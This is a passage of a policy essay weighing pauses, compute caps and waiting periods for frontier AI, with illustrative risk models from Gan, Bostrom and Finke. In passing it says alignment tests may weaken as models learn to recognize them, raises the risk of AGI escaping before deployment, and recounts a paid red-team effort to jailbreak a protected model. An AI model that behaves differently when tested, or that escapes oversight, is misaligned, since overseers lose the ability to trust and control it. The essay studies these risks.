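OpenAI has suggested a more objective trigger. On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not pass until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of OpenAI's scores, which are logarithms of perplexity, so a lower score means better prediction. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw models become transformative in mathematics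 and hacking. It expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 40%, and a model at 0.7 would give it about 50%.

Perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI made them almost three years apart and the later model was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity would have missed it. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because they depend on how each company divides text into pieces. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026), Pachocki did not say what the first limit should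 be or when it should start.

For now, compute caps look like the better main tool, because auditors can measure compute much more reliably than risk. A waiting period would complement them well, since it has most of its effect late in the takeoff, when a fixed cap adds less time. felipecalerof would also tax research compute below the cap, so that companies drop their least valuable projects first. Governments should still be able to block a clearly dangerous model, but they shouldn't count on recognizing every dangerous model.

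### How much time do people need?

In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to work on alignment. He thinks this time would be much more useful now than in 2023, because current models provide endless material on how alignment succeeds and fails.

Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so slowing down for that long would probably need an international agreement. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a long slowdown such as Plan A. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the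 race.

Some supporters of pacing want much less than either. Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

Amodei and Lifland may disagree more about how much risk is acceptable than about how useful a year is. In Gan's model, each year of safety research cuts the later danger by about 64%. If the leading company did extra safety research and then went through the same takeoff, its chance of causing a catastrophe would fall as follows.

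| Extra years of safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 2% |

Two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei expects, but the remaining 16% is far from the "very small" risk that he said in November was possible. Reaching that level would take four years or more. These numbers are only illustrative and assume that each year of research helps as much as the one before. Progress could be slower if researchers learned all they could from current models and then had to wait for more capable ones, or faster if AI became good at alignment research.

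Amodei's proposed law would not provide even the lower amount. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of office work by about 1.7 times the length of the wait. If that ratio held for longer periods, a waiting period of about seven months would delay automation by a year, and the nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested would delay it by about 15 months. Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, so a delay of a year or two could use up all of it. China would also slow down somewhat, because its companies would have less advanced American models to copy or steal. But meeting the target that Amodei set in September would probably also require China's cooperation, or at least stronger chip controls.

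The value of the time also depends on what people do with it. Carlsmith lists restraint as one of three things that make AI development safer, along with progress on safety and better ways to evaluate risk. Amodei wants companies to spend the time aligning and safeguarding their models, outside evaluators to confirm the results, and the public to debate how society should use AI. Fist and Khan would move people and compute from the riskiest research to defenses against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, and to uses of existing AI in other fields. They think this could keep overall innovation from slowing.

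OpenAI wants above all to be able to monitor its models, which it does mainly by reading the reasoning they write down. Pachocki wants a successor to that method before companies pass the first limit. He expects the current alignment tests to become less reliable as models get better at recognizing them. AI will probably help with this research, but he doubts it will help enough for the research to keep up if pretraining accelerates in 2027. If he is right, companies can't rely on a faster takeoff to solve the problems it creates, and safety researchers will need a slowdown that lasts until they have a working method.

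## Could attempts at prevention do more harm than good?

A slowdown that lasts until safety researchers have a working method could be very long, and a long slowdown has its own dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways a pause on AI, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Many of them depend on how governments design the pause.

| Objection | What it applies to |
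|---|---|
| Progress builds up, then comes all at once | Halts that let chips or ideas accumulate and then end suddenly |
| People live with existing dangers for longer | Any delay in which safety research achieves little |
| Work moves to secret or careless developers | Halts that leave out a capable country, company or army |
| People lose the benefits of advanced AI | Every form of prevention that works, especially if it lasts for decades |
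| Enforcement concentrates power | Every enforced halt, but mainly long ones |
| The halt ends too early or never ends | Conditional halts with badly chosen rules for ending them |

### Would progress build up during a halt?

A halt on training can create an overhang of unused chips and algorithms. The longer the halt lasts, the more this overhang can shorten the time available to respond after it ends.

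Suppose that AI normally takes 12 months to get from the first clear warning to the point where it can do irreversible harm, and that people need four months to respond. They have eight months to spare. Now suppose that governments halt AI just before that warning, while the world's compute keeps doubling every six months. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. With k times as much compute, the 12 months therefore shrink to

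12 / 5^(log₁₀ k)

| Length of halt | Compute | From warning to harm | Time to spare if the response takes 4 months | Time to spare if it takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 12 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 1 year | 4× | 4.6 months | 0.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 2 years | 16× | 1.7 months | 2.3 months too late | 0.7 months |
| 3 years | 64× | 0.7 months | 3.3 months too late | 0.3 months too late |

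The 12 months and the response times are invented. With these numbers, a two-year halt would make things worse unless people used it to prepare a much faster response.

Tom Davidson applies the same estimate to Plan A, in which compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks, and if it broke down in 2040, about a day. A day is hard to believe, because some experiments can't start until others finish, however many chips a company has. But even a two-month takeoff would be too fast for most governments to respond.

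Algorithmic ideas could accumulate as well as chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculated how many known innovations researchers could have developed under various limits on compute, and concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, a faster takeoff is not always more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) again separates the danger of the current model from the danger of each advance. A company with more chips gets through the takeoff faster, so it spends less time with each dangerous model. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if safety researchers learn nothing in that year. A pause that begins after month 12.8 of the 18-month takeoff raises the chance, because the company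 spends the pause with a much more dangerous model.

This result assumes that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If people need time to notice and correct mistakes, as the argument about the response window implies, fast advances are more dangerous and the benefit could disappear. Gan acknowledges that the worry about stored-up progress depends on this assumption. The AI Futures Project has also warned that compute left unused under an agreement could cause a very fast takeoff afterwards.

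The extra chips could also make AI safer. If compute doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. In Gan's example, the company spends that year entirely on safety research, then follows the old schedule and puts all its spare compute into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is about 30% less productive than Gan assumes. Customers would get no AI services for 30 months. In a milder version, they would lose only about 4% of five years' services, and the risk would again be 8%. Either version works only if someone stops the company from using its new chips to catch up.

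MIRI's limits on chip production and Plan A's destruction of new data centers after a failed deal would both reduce the build-up of chips, but they wouldn't slow the build-up of ideas.

### What if the extra time achieves nothing?

A delay exposes people for longer to the risks of existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might have reduced. It is worthwhile only if people use the time well. Gan also calculates that if safety research achieved nothing, a rule that leaves companies 7.7% of their compute for making models more capable would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the takeoff would last longer. A waiting period would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of its delay comes late in the takeoff.

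In ten other versions of the example, which vary how safety research works, the limits on compute always lowered the chance, by 15 to 71 points. The waiting period's effect ranged from a fall of 36 points to a rise of 12. This is a reason not to rely on a waiting period alone, although it is the measure Amodei has asked Congress for. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk, so governments should fund that research before they count on the delay to make AI safer.

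### Would the work move somewhere worse?

If a halt covers only some developers, the others can carry on and may hire the people who had to stop. Bostrom warns that the work could continue in secret or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. If the halt exempts national security, it could move into the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the political systems where companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, so democracies should build it first. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, though the argument may still be right.

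Suppose a careful developer has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first and would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time, while a careless rival would cause one 60% of the time. Without a halt, the risk is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 28%

If only the careful developer stops, the risk during the halt is 60% times the chance that the rival finishes before the halt ends. The halt does harm if that chance is above 47%. The chance may stay below 47% for a year or two if the rival has few chips and relies on copying the leader, but probably won't if the rival is only a few months behind. In Gan's model of two competing countries, domestic rules that made the leader safer could likewise raise the overall risk.

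The best reply is that most people who want a halt want everyone to stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which mainly asks for a treaty that China would also sign. The essay estimates that more modest safety rules would cost the United States perhaps 1–2% of its advantage. This is a good reply for safety rules and mutual halts, but not for a long halt by one country.

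A mutual halt could still push some work into secret programs, and accusations of cheating could lead to war, as they did in Iraq in 2003.

Bostrom finds a pause more attractive if the leading developer does it alone, using up its lead. Such a pause would require no new authority and would end automatically when a competitor caught up. But the leading companies are at most a few months apart, so the pause would be short.

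Even a campaign that fails to halt AGI development could do harm. If people call for a pause too early and nothing bad happens, the public may ignore the next warning. A campaign could also polarize opinion or persuade governments that AI is a prize worth racing for. So far there is little sign that early warnings have discredited the idea of a pause. The failure of the 2023 open letter, for example, did not prevent the employees' letter of 2026.

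### What would people lose by waiting?

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from disease and old age. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with the right aims could cure most diseases and reverse aging. He therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they would live another 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases average life expectancy when

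(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, so it is mainly an argument against a permanent ban. Waiting for a while may be better than either if safety research lowers the risk. Let p be the risk today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate afterwards. The best time to wait is

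t = (1/r) · ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105. For a starting risk of 50%, t is 9.4 years. By then the risk is about 19%, and another year of research would save no more life than ordinary deaths would take that year. The table gives more results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
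|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Some of these results depend heavily on people's values. With a 50% risk and slow research that cuts it by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If people care 3% less about each later year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life to be twice as good after the launch, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

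A more detailed version assumes that safety researchers learn fastest just after AGI exists, when they can study the real system. The best plan is then often to build AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it widely. In one scenario where AGI is ready today, the best pause is 1.3 years whether the risk is 20% or 50%. This advice is dangerous if AGI can escape before anyone decides to deploy it, because the pause would come after the most dangerous step.

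The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year. In fact, about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of a world population of 8.2 billion. With the lower rate, a 20% risk, and research that cuts that risk by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older.

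Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that many people care about future generations and would never accept a large risk of extinction in return for a very long life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a critic complained that the choice of moral theory had determined the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that governments care much more about current citizens than about people who might live in the distant future, and that philosophers often work out what follows from one theory. He had written earlier papers from the opposite point of view.

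Even moderate concern for the future changes the result. Suppose people value humanity's long-term survival as much as another 1,400 years of life each, and think humanity has a 90% chance of surviving without superintelligence. Launching is then better than never launching only if

(1 − x) · 2,800 > 40 + 0.9 · 1,400

so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 54%. If they value survival ten times as much, it falls to 18%.

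Losing AI's benefits is a serious objection to a permanent ban or a halt of several decades, but a weak one to a pause of a year or two that makes AI much safer. Medical AI would stay legal under MIRI's draft, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would permit more uses as researchers came to understand AI better. If the permitted systems led to effective treatments for aging, people could accept a much longer wait for superintelligence.

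### Who would hold the power?

Enforcing a halt requires watching data centers, inspecting code and punishing violations. A government could use the same powers against its critics or business rivals. Bostrom warns that the future could become more totalitarian, particularly if enforcement covers the whole world and nobody can escape it.

The longer a halt lasts, the more surveillance it needs. At first, inspectors would mostly need to watch a few companies and large data centers. But if algorithms kept getting three times as efficient each year, after five years MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about a fifteenth of an H100 (16 / 3⁵). A good gaming computer already exceeds that. Governments would then have to monitor people's homes or accept that the halt no longer worked. Limits on research could slow the efficiency gains, but governments would have to watch scientists to enforce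 them.

A halt could also protect the companies that are ahead. They could keep selling their best models, while newcomers could not train anything to compete with them. Governments could reduce this advantage by making leading companies offer their models to everyone on equal terms, or by taxing the extra profits. An agreement run by the United States and China would also leave other countries with little say.

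A race to build AGI also concentrates power. Whoever controlled the first obedient superintelligence might overrule every other company and government, which would be far worse than a powerful inspectorate. Bostrom thinks a well-verified international ban on all new frontier systems might avoid some risks of a national ban with a military exemption, such as a leader using secret AI to seize absolute power. Inspectors can also collect less information, for example by using equipment that reports only violations. These safeguards make a short halt fairly easy to defend, but they would be much harder to maintain for 50 years.

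### How would a halt end?

A conditional halt should end when AI development is safe enough, but there is no agreed way to tell when that is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes lifting the halt once humanity has justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. It leaves most of the details for later, including whether one secure and closely monitored AGI project could continue during the halt.

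In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Lennart Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute. The grades cover accuracy, which is how well a condition tracks the real danger, and sovereignty, which is how much freedom it leaves each country.

| Condition | Accuracy | Easy to verify | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
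| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A new body sets the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress on safety is the most accurate condition, but current methods fall far short of a strict version of it. In one experiment, developers paid testers to make a protected model produce harmful answers. After 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A model could pass every such test and still have harmful aims, so governments would also need evidence about its aims.

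A lack of incidents is easier to check but less convincing, because the halt itself prevents more dangerous models from being built. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The member countries would make the final decision, because they might not accept an expert council's view of how much risk to take. If they could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A country could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice.

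A fixed end date could make the halt collapse. Companies would prepare for that date and lobby against an extension, and five years of stored-up progress could then come all at once. A major power can also easily leave a treaty. The United States withdrew from one limiting missile defenses in 2002, and Japan ended one limiting warships by giving notice.

A halt with no end date could become permanent. Bostrom imagines leaders who always think it is too soon to restart. People in power are also rarely very old or very sick, so each new group of leaders might prefer to wait. If the public had come to see superintelligence as shameful, few politicians would dare to propose restarting.

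How long the halt lasts depends heavily on what happens when countries disagree about continuing it. Suppose two countries review the halt, and each independently has a 70% chance of wanting it to continue. If both must agree to continue, the halt survives the review 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If both must agree to end it, it survives 91% of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). After three such reviews, the chance that it is still in force is 12% under the first rule and 75% under the second.

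Finke's plan is closer to the first rule, so its main danger is an early collapse. As long as the risk of catastrophe is high, it would be safer to keep the current limit whenever countries disagree. They could then raise the limit in small steps. Each step would release only part of the stored-up progress and would be easier to agree on than ending the halt completely. If a new model turned out to be dangerous, governments could return to the previous limit.
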